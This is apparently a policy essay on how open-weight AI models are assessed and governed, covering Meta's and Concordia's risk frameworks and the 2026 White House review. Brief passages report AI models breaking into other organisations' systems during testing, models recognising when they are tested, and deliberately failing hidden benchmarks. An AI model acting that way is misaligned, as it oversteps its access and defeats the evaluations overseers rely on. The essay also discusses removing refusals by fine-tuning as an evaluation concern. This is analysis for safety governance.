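Meta calls each route to a catastrophe a threat scenario. Meta's current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, includes a scenario in which a small group with low or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex chemical or biological work. In another, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that human experts would need at least a month to find.

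According to the current version's change log, the 2025 rule had three risk levels. Meta would stop work on a Critical model, not release a High one, and release anything rated Moderate or lower. The main standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta now defines as being an essential controlling factor in the outcome. A model could therefore make an attack much easier and still pass if the attacker had another way to carry it out.

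*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticised Meta for releasing the open-weight Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of it against the framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing anything, so Meta hadn't broken its rule.

### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta made it easier for a model to be rated High, but made the consequences of that rating less strict. The table shows the current criteria with the old and new instructions.

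| Level | Criterion since April 2026 | 2025 instruction | 2026 instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned setting | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
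| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute | Release | Deploy |

To "substantially contribute", a model only has to be a material factor in the outcome. But Meta can now deploy a High model if it shows that its safeguards bring the risk down to Moderate. For a closed model, those safeguards could include filters and account checks, but these don't come with an open-weight model when somebody downloads it. Meta also says its tests of open releases will consider attackers who can train the model further. Few existing safeguards would pass such tests, so if Meta applies them strictly, the looser rule for High models mostly benefits its closed models.

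Meta first tests a model's hacking ability with simple challenges. If the model solves at least 75 per cent of them in any category within ten tries, Meta provisionally rates it High and moves on to harder tests. A model with a 13 per cent chance of success on each try would reach that mark if the tries were independent, since 1 − 0.87^10 is about 0.75. To keep the High rating, the model might have to break into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or produce a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software.

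In Meta's example of an acceptable result for biology, a model refuses or safely answers at least 80 per cent of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and 40 per cent when testers try to trick it. These figures are of little use for an open-weight release, because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing.

The 2026 version also names Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who set the risk level, based on tests of the model without its safeguards. Either of them can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta's board oversees compliance. Meta added loss of human control over AI as a third area of risk. It also promised to publish a preparedness report on every "Frontier AI" release and to update the report if a closed model becomes open.

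### Muse Spark stays closed, Muse Glimmer goes out

Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed but assessed it under the framework. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* gives the evidence behind the launch. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that uses several AI agents together on hard problems, and concludes that the risk levels stayed the same. A separate report covers Muse Spark 1.1. Meta may have kept the weights private for reasons other than safety. *Life After Llama* connects the decision with Meta's product plans and its competition for business customers.

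In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under the Apache 2.0 licence. A compressed version fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Mark Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay, quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), that the United States should remove the hurdles that make it harder for American open models to compete.

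Meta decided that its framework didn't apply to Glimmer. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, gives the reason as Glimmer being generally less capable than Muse Spark. Under the framework, a model counts as Frontier AI if it meets any of three conditions:

- It is probably more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models.
- It is probably at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe.
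- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.

Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it Moderate or lower in all three areas. Verdict repeats Meta's claim that it assessed the model for open release across all relevant categories, but Meta only inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control, because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had the same ratings in those two areas.

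Meta did test Glimmer in chemistry and biology, where it scored below the larger open model Kimi K3 on all six tests on the card. The gap was 17 points on one test but less than two on a test of laboratory procedures. The comparison supports Meta's conclusion that the release was unlikely to enable new threats, at least for the model as shipped. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* also puts Glimmer slightly behind Qwen3.6, an open model of similar size, on an independent index of general ability.

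The card doesn't mention any test of a copy trained to be dangerous, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Meta's framework calls for this kind of specialised training before an open-weight release only if the model counts as Frontier AI. The missing test also weakens the inference from Muse Spark, because outsiders could not retrain that model, while anyone can retrain Glimmer. The inference may still be right, since extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking ability.

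Meta also promised in August to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It would be harder to argue that a model that powerful falls outside the framework.

### Green, Yellow and Red

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) covers open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the best available. Five of its eight contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.AI, so Z.AI helped write a framework for the kind of model it releases.

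A developer places each model in one of three zones. The developer can publish the weights of a Green model, with ordinary documentation and a way to report problems. A Yellow model needs safeguards and a restricted or staged release, for example to vetted researchers, or through a hosted service while the developer considers publishing the weights. The developer suspends the release of a Red model until it has re-evaluated the model.

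A model is Red if it crosses a "red line", meaning an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable. "Yellow lines" are early warnings. Tse and colleagues took both from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory issued in July 2026. The red lines cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Their specifications are in the July framework, so a developer needs both documents.

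Meta concentrates on what the model could help an attacker do. Tse and colleagues also ask where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. They recommend a "holistic judgment" of all four questions rather than a test for each. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country where laboratories screen every order for synthetic DNA but not in one where they don't. This approach suits a service offered in one country but is harder to apply to weights that anyone in the world can download. A cautious developer would have to judge a release by the least prepared country it is likely to reach.

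Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues don't give the scores that justified each step.

### Modified copies and later reclassification

A model is Green only if its risk is acceptable both as released and after changes other people might make, including removing its refusals or training it to do harm. The developer must test a range of possible changes, such as further training, direct edits to the weights and merging with another model. Tse and colleagues also set a lower danger threshold for open models, because a closed model's filters and access limits reduce its risk.

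The open-weight risk framework of November 2026 is pessimistic about safeguards inside the weights. It cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. According to the framework, leaving hazardous material out of the training data, as Arc did with Evo 2, seems more durable, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

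Under the open-weight risk framework, the developer should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, the tools it can use or how it is released to the public. Meta, by contrast, presumes that a minor change does not alter a model's risk level, even if the change increases a dangerous ability.

If a published model later turns out to be Red, Tse and colleagues say the response must shift to the "ecosystem", but they give no procedure for this. Their other recommendations suggest it might involve hosting sites checking users' identities and monitoring use, companies sharing early warnings, and researchers tracing modified copies back to the original model. Attackers can defeat the tracing methods with some effort, and a re-uploaded copy may not keep the original's restrictions on use, so in practice a late Red rating would mostly serve as a warning to defenders.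 The framework also leaves open who is responsible when somebody modifies a model to cause harm.

### How the assumed attacker changes the verdict

Both rules require a developer to imagine an attacker. Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University that appeared online in August 2026, describes the attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several tiers, which Zhang bases on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The developer should choose the tiers before testing, so that it can't look at the scores and then decide that only a weak attacker was realistic. Zhang doesn't try to settle how much risk is acceptable.

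Suppose a company wants to publish a 70-billion-parameter model for finding flaws in software. With its refusals removed, the model solves a simple web-hacking challenge 10 per cent of the time. If the tries are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). That is below Meta's 75 per cent threshold, so if the model does no better in any other category, it would be rated Moderate or lower for hacking under Meta's rule.

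An attacker with time for thirty tries would have a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. One with money and skill might instead train the model to succeed on 16 per cent of tries, which gives an 83 per cent chance over ten tries. The real gains would be smaller, since models tend to repeat their mistakes. Prior knowledge could also matter, because an experienced hacker would notice when the model was stuck and redirect it. An automated test wouldn't measure this.

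Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four broader types. Ordinary users rely on published tricks, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors have means comparable to the developer's. Since one professional team can retrain a model for everyone else, the company can't dismiss the 83 per cent figure by arguing that most people lack the skill.

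### One model under both rules

The frameworks differ first on whether they cover the web-hacking model. If the company also has a closed model that is slightly better at hacking, the open model would probably fall outside Meta's framework, as Glimmer did. Its training on 15 trillion tokens used about 6 per cent of the 10^26 operations that would bring it back in. The November framework covers any model that is close to the frontier.

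The company follows Meta's procedure anyway and tests the retrained copy. The copy solves 83 per cent of the web challenges and gets a provisional High rating, which requires the harder tests. In those tests, the copy finds no critical flaw in popular software, but it breaks into one simulated company network, setting off an alarm on the way.

| Question | Meta's rule | November 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
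| Does it cover the model? | Probably not, because the company already has a better one | Yes, because the model is close to the frontier |
| Which version counts? | The retrained copy, if the company applies the rule anyway | Any version an attacker could realistically make |
| Does the alarm matter? | Yes, because Meta's example of High requires an undetected break-in | Only where somebody is watching for alarms |
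| Likely verdict | Moderate or lower, so publish the weights | Yellow, so restrict or stage the release |

The verdicts differ mainly because of the alarm. Meta's example assumes a network with standard defences. Under the November framework, the company also has to consider a small hospital where nobody reads the alerts at night. The company would probably give the model to security firms first, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had the weights.

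Either framework could also lead to a different verdict. Meta's framework gives an undetected break-in as an example, so an official could still rate the model High. A company using the November framework could argue that defenders would gain more than attackers and rate the model Green. If the model had not set off the alarm, both frameworks would probably have kept the weights private for at least a while, since the company has no safeguard that survives retraining.

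### Tiered release

In a July 2025 proposal that appeared again in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues also suggest replacing the choice between open and closed models with several levels of access. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, as with some medical databases. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these levels.

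The web-hacking model would probably go to verified researchers. They could study its weights, which a hosted service wouldn't allow, but a single leak would make the model open-weight. Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that the developer would have to keep paying for the access system. Licence terms are cheaper but hard to enforce once the weights are public. The proposal cites alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, which their licence forbade.

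The proposal doesn't set the score thresholds for moving a model from one level to the next. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, because formal international standards would take too long. The White House review of frontier models is unlikely to enforce such thresholds, since it exempts open-weight models.

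### Thresholds without tests

Özcan and colleagues object that when companies set their own thresholds and keep their tests private, outsiders can't verify whether a company followed its thresholds or whether the thresholds work. One company can then publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They point out that Anthropic warned of potentially high weapons risks from its closed model Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 was dangerous. But nobody outside Anthropic could check whether it was, because the company hadn't disclosed its tests.

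The objection applies strongly to the November framework, because two developers could agree on every test result and still put the same model in different zones if they disagreed about how well society would cope. Tse and colleagues expect different actors to reach different conclusions about the same model. Meta's rule is easier to check, since an outsider could run similar hacking challenges on published weights. But Meta has no fixed set of tests, can revise its example thresholds, and leaves the final decision to its own executives.

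Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some discretion. A fixed test can become too easy within months, and Tse and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. A developer that had to follow the score might publish a model its own experts considered dangerous. But discretion can also lead to unsafe releases, because a company that has promised a release, or is losing customers to a rival's open model, has a reason to find a borderline result reassuring.

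A developer could limit this problem by publishing its tests, the attacker it assumes and the passing scores before it tests a model, and by explaining any later departure from them. It could still hold back a model that passed.

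## The White House review of frontier models and its exemption for open weights

Under both Meta's rule and the November framework, the developer decides whether to publish. Since June 2026 the federal government has also had a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. People who know its rules say it covers only closed models. The White House hasn't published the rules, so it is hard to be sure how the exemption for open weights works or whether it still applies.

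### The June order

President Donald Trump created the review in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. Most of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with defending computer systems. It sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws, and tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

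That section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things. One was to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could guide somebody through growing a dangerous virus would stay below the threshold if it were bad at breaking into computers. Evo 2 would have fallen far below it, and most of OpenAI's concerns about gpt-oss in biology would have been irrelevant to the threshold.

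The agencies also had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Press reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Public release comes after the partner stage, and the order sets no length for that stage. This sequence suits a company that runs its model on its own computers and can open access gradually. A developer that posts its weights in a single upload has no partner stage, so it would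 have to add one.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This offers limited protection because it applies only to that section. The Commerce Department's export powers come from an act of Congress, and the department used them against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce the word "voluntary".

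*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the review voluntary "in name only". The government was already reviewing models before the framework existed. According to Forlini, it worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google said later that month that it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. After the order against Anthropic, few companies are likely to refuse an invitation to be tested.

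### The August framework

An official said in early August that the administration had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. White House staff went through it with the industry on 4 August. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* lists Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI as participants, and Forlini adds Microsoft and some smaller companies.

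The White House kept the document private. CBS News reported that it was unpublished on 10 September, and it was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers. Almost everything below about its contents therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Their accounts agree on the main points, but they describe the same meeting, and the reporters may have shared some sources.

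According to the sources in Axios' *Scoop*, the most detailed account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on American media, describes a narrower review, limited to closed American models that show state-of-the-art hacking and cyber defence abilities on benchmarks. It also cites the Wall Street Journal's point that companies and the White House may disagree about what counts as state of the art.

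"State of the art" is an odd standard for a safety review because it changes as better models appear. A model could qualify in August but not in December, though it would be just as good at breaking into a hospital's network. The NSA's threshold in the June order could stay fixed, but it isn't clear how the two standards relate.

Axios also reports that during the 30 days the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Employees would have limited access, though Axios doesn't specify whose employees. Officials from several agencies would take part. The administration encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, which makes the results more relevant to the product but leaves less time to fix problems.

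The framework exempts open models by leaving them out of its definition. This exemption appears to date from August, because the June order refers simply to "AI models". A separate passage states that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once they have been released, but this has little practical effect, since nobody can recall published weights.

The exemption also covers Chinese models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The government can still test these models after their release. The Commerce Department's AI testers had evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by July, and the NSA can download published weights without asking anyone.

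### Every model starts out closed

Before release, nobody outside the company has a model's weights, so whether the model is open or closed depends on how its developer plans to release it. Suppose two companies finish models that are equally good at finding software flaws. If one company plans to sell access through a website, its model falls under the review. The other company's model is apparently exempt if it plans to post the weights, although that model will be harder to control.

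A company could also sell access first and publish the weights some months later, as Meta said it would with Muse Spark 1.2. Government testers of the closed version would presumably assume that the company's filters and account checks were in place, but the public copy would lack them. Or a company might announce an open release to avoid the review and then delay the upload indefinitely. The public accounts don't explain how the framework handles either case. Under a sensible rule, developers would say what they intend to release in the next few months, and the government would repeat the tests if those plans changed.

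### What happened to the exemption

The exemption looked temporary from the start. At the 4 August meeting, officials told the companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) described open models as excluded "at least for now", and Xinhua reported that exempt models might face review later if they made a breakthrough in capability.

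On 12 August, eight days after the meeting, WIRED reported that the exemption would end for open models with frontier capabilities, which would have been a major change. The next day, MacCarthy (2026) still treated the exemption as current and argued against it in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The administration doesn't appear to have announced the change by early December.

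The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the exemption survives. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out in June that classifying the process gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice. Officials could have told only the large companies about a change. So in December an open-weight developer with a very capable model couldn't tell from public documents whether the government expected to see the model before release, and would be wise to ask.

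The administration's new AI task force hasn't publicly settled the question either. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December, members of the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed an accord with the administration on controlling their models. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says each company promised that by 31 December 2026 it would have its own team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for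 an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

The report of the meeting doesn't mention open weights, although Meta and Nvidia both publish them. Some of the promised controls would make little sense for a model with open weights. The companies agreed to monitor their models so that they don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Nvidia can monitor a model on its own machines, but not a copy of Nemotron, its open model, on someone else's server.

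Congress may act before the task force does. On the day of the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models, according to Reuters. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would expand the reporting of safety incidents. The published outlines of her changes don't show whether open weights would be exempt.

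### NTIA's advice from 2024

The government had studied open weights before. President Biden requested a report on them in his 2023 executive order on AI, and NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, published it in July 2024. NTIA recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future.

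NTIA also wanted the government to collect evidence about these models, evaluate it against agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access to some weights. It suggested watching how long open models took to catch up with closed ones.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but NTIA's first conclusion remains largely in effect, since open-weight developers still need no federal approval. Its call for the government to gather evidence about open models has been followed less closely. The August framework covers testing of closed models, and its benchmark is classified, so it adds little public evidence about open ones. The Commerce Department's evaluations of Chinese models are closer to what NTIA recommended.

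OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Those models were closed, so the incidents aren't direct evidence about open weights, but a downloadable model might be able to do the same once it is as capable.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimated the gap at about three months in October 2025. The Commerce Department's testers estimated a larger gap for leading Chinese open models in 2026, about eight months in May and six in July. CNN reports that experts believe the gap is "mere months" but gives no figure.

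The testers used different tests and looked at different models, so these numbers don't show that open models fell behind and then started to recover. A range of three to eight months is probably about as precise as this evidence allows, and it may soon be out of date. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and The Straits Times counts it among a wave of open systems that rival the top American ones.

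The best defence of the exemption is the gap between closed and open models. If new hacking abilities nearly always appear in closed models first, testing those models shows the government what open models will be able to do later. Suppose tests in January show that a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and the government and its trusted partners start fixing the flaw that month. A six-month gap gives them until about July before anyone can download a model that does the same. If the gap is three months, they have until April, which isn't long for a hospital that has to test every update before installing it.

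This works only if the closed developer volunteers its model, and if the gap in hacking ability is similar to the gap in general ability. A developer could train a fairly small open model only on security work, and it might be better than any other model at finding flaws but much worse at everything else. The government would then have no warning until the model was available to download.

### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

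Supporters of the exemption can also argue that most open releases add little to what people can already do. OpenAI used tests to support this argument about gpt-oss, but the exemption covers all open models without requiring any tests.

How much a new open model appears to add depends on which existing models a reviewer compares it with. Suppose it finds 78 out of 100 known software flaws, the best earlier open model finds 55, and the best closed model finds 80. The new model then finds 23 more flaws than the best model anyone could already download, but adds nothing when compared with the closed model.

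The relevant figure depends on the attacker. A skilled criminal who can trick the closed model into helping gains very little from the release. But someone whose account the closed model's developer keeps blocking was previously limited to the open model that found 55. Most of the additional risk comes from people like this, and comparing the new model only with closed ones would hide it.

If the new model had found 57 flaws, the release would have added just two, and a month of government testing would have been mostly wasted. The case for reviewing every open model is therefore poor, but there is a much better one for reviewing the few that go well beyond the best public weights. WIRED's report suggests that some officials had reached a similar view.

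### Mistakes that cannot be corrected

The review covers the models whose developers can most easily fix a mistake after release. Anthropic was able to switch Fable off in June and add a new filter before bringing it back, which it couldn't have done if the weights had been published. If the government has time to test only some models before release, the fact that published weights can't be recalled is a strong reason to include the most capable open models.

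However, closed models are still the most capable, so they are likely to develop dangerous abilities first. They also reach far more people on the first day. To learn much about an open model, the government would have to fine-tune it the way an attacker might, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Thirty days may be enough for that if the government has the computing power and specialist data, but public accounts of the framework don't describe any testing of this kind.

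A pre-release review could still be worthwhile for finding flaws to fix, even if the government has no power to stop the release. If testers discover that a model can exploit a weakness in a common router, they can tell the manufacturer before the weights are published.

### China and the reach of an American review

In July the American and Chinese governments both seemed ready to restrict open weights. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected Washington to put some Chinese technology companies on its export blacklist, and reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and improperly copying abilities from American models. Two weeks later the administration told American companies that it wouldn't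 test Chinese open models under the framework.

The White House could hardly have included open models in a voluntary pre-release review. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has little reason to give the NSA its unreleased weights. The review would in practice cover only American open models, and a cautious American developer might delay a release while its Chinese competitor posted a similar model. The five senators made a related complaint about closed models when they warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" that make Chinese alternatives look more predictable.

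Just Security adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model from scratch. They will build on whichever open models are available and adapt them to local languages and laws. If those models are all Chinese, the United States loses influence over the way much of the world uses AI.

An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August makes the domestic version of this argument, that America wins by getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms and small businesses. It also argues that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and protect customers from depending on a single supplier. Pierre Stock of Mistral told CNN that banks and other regulated companies use open models to build cyber defences they control themselves.

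These are good reasons not to ban open weights, but weaker reasons to exempt them from a voluntary test lasting up to 30 days. A hospital that plans to use a model for five years can probably wait another month for it. The delay would matter more to a developer racing a Chinese release, though a model that only matches one already public least needs a review. The decision is harder for an American open model that is clearly ahead, because delaying it might slightly reduce the country's influence, but it would also be the most useful to attackers.

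Most of the people making these arguments have a commercial interest in the outcome. Microsoft and Nvidia earn money when customers run open models on their cloud services and chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, and Anthropic's closed models compete with cheaper open ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has no such commercial interest, but he is defending a policy. He told a security conference in August that open models have a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. The objection about obsolescence is stronger against fixed rules written into law than against a test that officials can update every week.

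### The burden on small developers

A review like the one Axios describes would be expensive for a start-up, which would need secure storage, access logs and staff who could deal with several agencies. The start-up might also have investors waiting for a launch. Large companies already have lawyers and security teams for this.

But the extension would cover few small companies. Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and an extension limited to frontier-level open models would presumably do the same. The start-ups it did cover would be those that had spent heavily on computing, such as Arcee AI, which plans a trillion-parameter model. They might be able to tolerate a month of government testing if they knew about it when they set the release date.

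The exemption can also hurt small developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that open-weight companies weren't sure whether they could submit their models. A rural hospital, for example, may choose a closed model that the government has tested over a safer open model that the government hasn't tested, because a government test is easier to explain to the board. Letting open-weight developers submit their models voluntarily would solve this.

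### Secret criteria

Companies that have read the framework know roughly which abilities will attract attention and can plan their training, safeguards and launch dates around them. Others may not learn that their model matters to the government until an official calls. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this favours the large companies and reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. Few of the companies that saw it in advance were open-source developers.

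The complaint needs some qualification, since Meta and Nvidia, which publish open models, attended the meeting, as did some smaller companies. Open-weight developers also lose less from not knowing the rules while the exemption lasts, because the rules mostly don't apply to them. The disadvantage would become serious if the exemption ended quietly, because the newly covered developers would know the least about the process.

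Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the secrecy would leave researchers and American allies to guess how the policy worked. It was unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the decision to keep the framework secret "baffling" and wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

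The administration hasn't publicly explained why the framework is secret, so any case for secrecy is partly inferred. The case for keeping the benchmark secret is good. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them, or to fail them on purpose. The tests might also rely on unfixed software flaws, and publishing those would help attackers immediately. Developers also need to know that the government will protect their unreleased models, which the June order promises through confidentiality and nondisclosure rules.

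None of this requires secrecy about the definition of a covered model, the timetable or the exemption for open weights. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. It doesn't require the White House to publish the framework, as Axios pointed out, but it does allow publication. The White House could publish the framework and keep the test questions classified. Attackers would learn very little from the exemption for open models, but knowing about it could help developers decide whether to delay a launch. Officials may prefer secrecy because it lets them change the rules quickly, which fits Cairncross's call for a "flexible" structure, but they could also change a public document quickly.

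Bessent has proposed a separate regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American brokers largely regulate themselves. According to the Straits Times, the new regulator would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. This might produce clearer rules than a classified process, though large companies would probably have the most influence in writing them.

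### The Manhattan Institute's exchange

In October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed protecting AI companies from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In exchange, the companies would release models openly on a schedule, as long as the models passed independent tests.

The proposal has two advantages over a blanket exemption. Models are tested before their weights are released, when a bad result can still change the decision. The release schedule also gives defenders a date to work towards. If a company had to publish each model's weights a year after launching it as a closed product, hospitals and software makers would have that year to fix the flaws the model could exploit. By then the model might also add little to what was already public, since at the gaps measured in 2026, other open models would probably have caught up with it several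 months earlier.

The schedule could also put pressure on the testers to pass a model, since a company that missed a release date would lose its antitrust protection. Somebody other than the company should therefore choose and pay the testers. But a company that would rather keep a profitable model closed might want it to fail, and could put little effort into making it safe enough to publish. The law would have to say whether such a company keeps its protection.

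Antitrust protection is most useful to large companies that want to make agreements with each other, so a start-up that already publishes all its weights would gain little by joining. The tests wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai either, so the plan would mostly add open models from the big American closed developers.

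## One release followed through a review

The release in this section is invented. A materials group at a national laboratory has fine-tuned an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters to predict how ceramics behave at high temperatures. The group trained it on 60,000 measurement records: 40,000 from published papers, 17,000 from its own measurements, and 3,000 supplied under a confidentiality agreement by a company that makes furnace linings. The group wants to publish the weights, the training code and the 57,000 records that didn't come from the company.

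The laboratory and its procedure are invented too, though the procedure borrows several rules from real institutions.

### What starts a review

The group first wants to email the weights to a friend at a university, who has offered to try them on some unusual samples. Even that needs a review. Berkeley Lab requires its developers to report software before giving it, even for free, to anyone outside the laboratory, including other research institutions. The invented laboratory has the same rule but also names model weights and datasets, since a researcher could honestly think that a file of numbers isn't software.

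A rule this broad brings in a lot of requests, most of them harmless, so the laboratory needs a quick way to sort them.

### The short form

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center starts an open-source release with a form that requires a list of dependencies (the outside packages the software uses), a civil servant as sponsor, and approval from everyone named as an innovator. The invented laboratory has the same requirements, except that its sponsor is a staff scientist. Approval from every author is useful because the person who fills in the form may not know where all the data came from.

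The authors then answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" to six questions:

- Did anyone outside the laboratory supply files or training data under an agreement?
- Does any file describe identifiable people?
- Is the subject on the export control officer's list?
- Does the release include model weights?
- Does it include other people's code or weights under a licence the laboratory hasn't already approved?
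- Could it help somebody do something that a law or the laboratory's policy restricts, better than public tools already do?

If every answer is "no", the request is routine and goes through the automated scans and one software reviewer, who has five working days. A "don't know" counts as a "yes", and each "yes" sends the request to the reviewer for that subject only. The ceramics group answers "yes" about the company, the export list and the weights, so its request goes to the reviewers for those subjects but not to the privacy officer.

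Like the Genesis Open Models application, the form works only if the authors know what is in their files and are willing to admit it.

### Who reviews the model, and what they see

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has four kinds of reviewer for code, and the ceramics model also gets four, though not the same ones.

| Reviewer | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Software reviewer | The full repository with its history, and the scan reports |
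| Partnerships office | The company's agreement, and a list of which records trained the model |
| Export control officer | The dataset, and a note on what each ceramic is used for |
| Model reviewer from another group | The weights, the training log and all 60,000 records |

The export control officer is interested because a ceramic that survives in a furnace might also protect a missile. The officer decides that the group's own measurements are fundamental research under the Export Administration Regulations and that the papers are already public, but the company's records are neither fundamental research nor public.

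The model reviewer compares the fine-tuned model with the open-weight model it started from, which anyone can already download. On 100 questions about restricted materials, the original gets 31 right and the new version 33, so the release seems to add little. The laboratory can't afford malicious fine-tuning on the scale OpenAI used for gpt-oss, so the reviewer instead spends a day training a copy on public papers about missile materials and finds that its score hardly changes.

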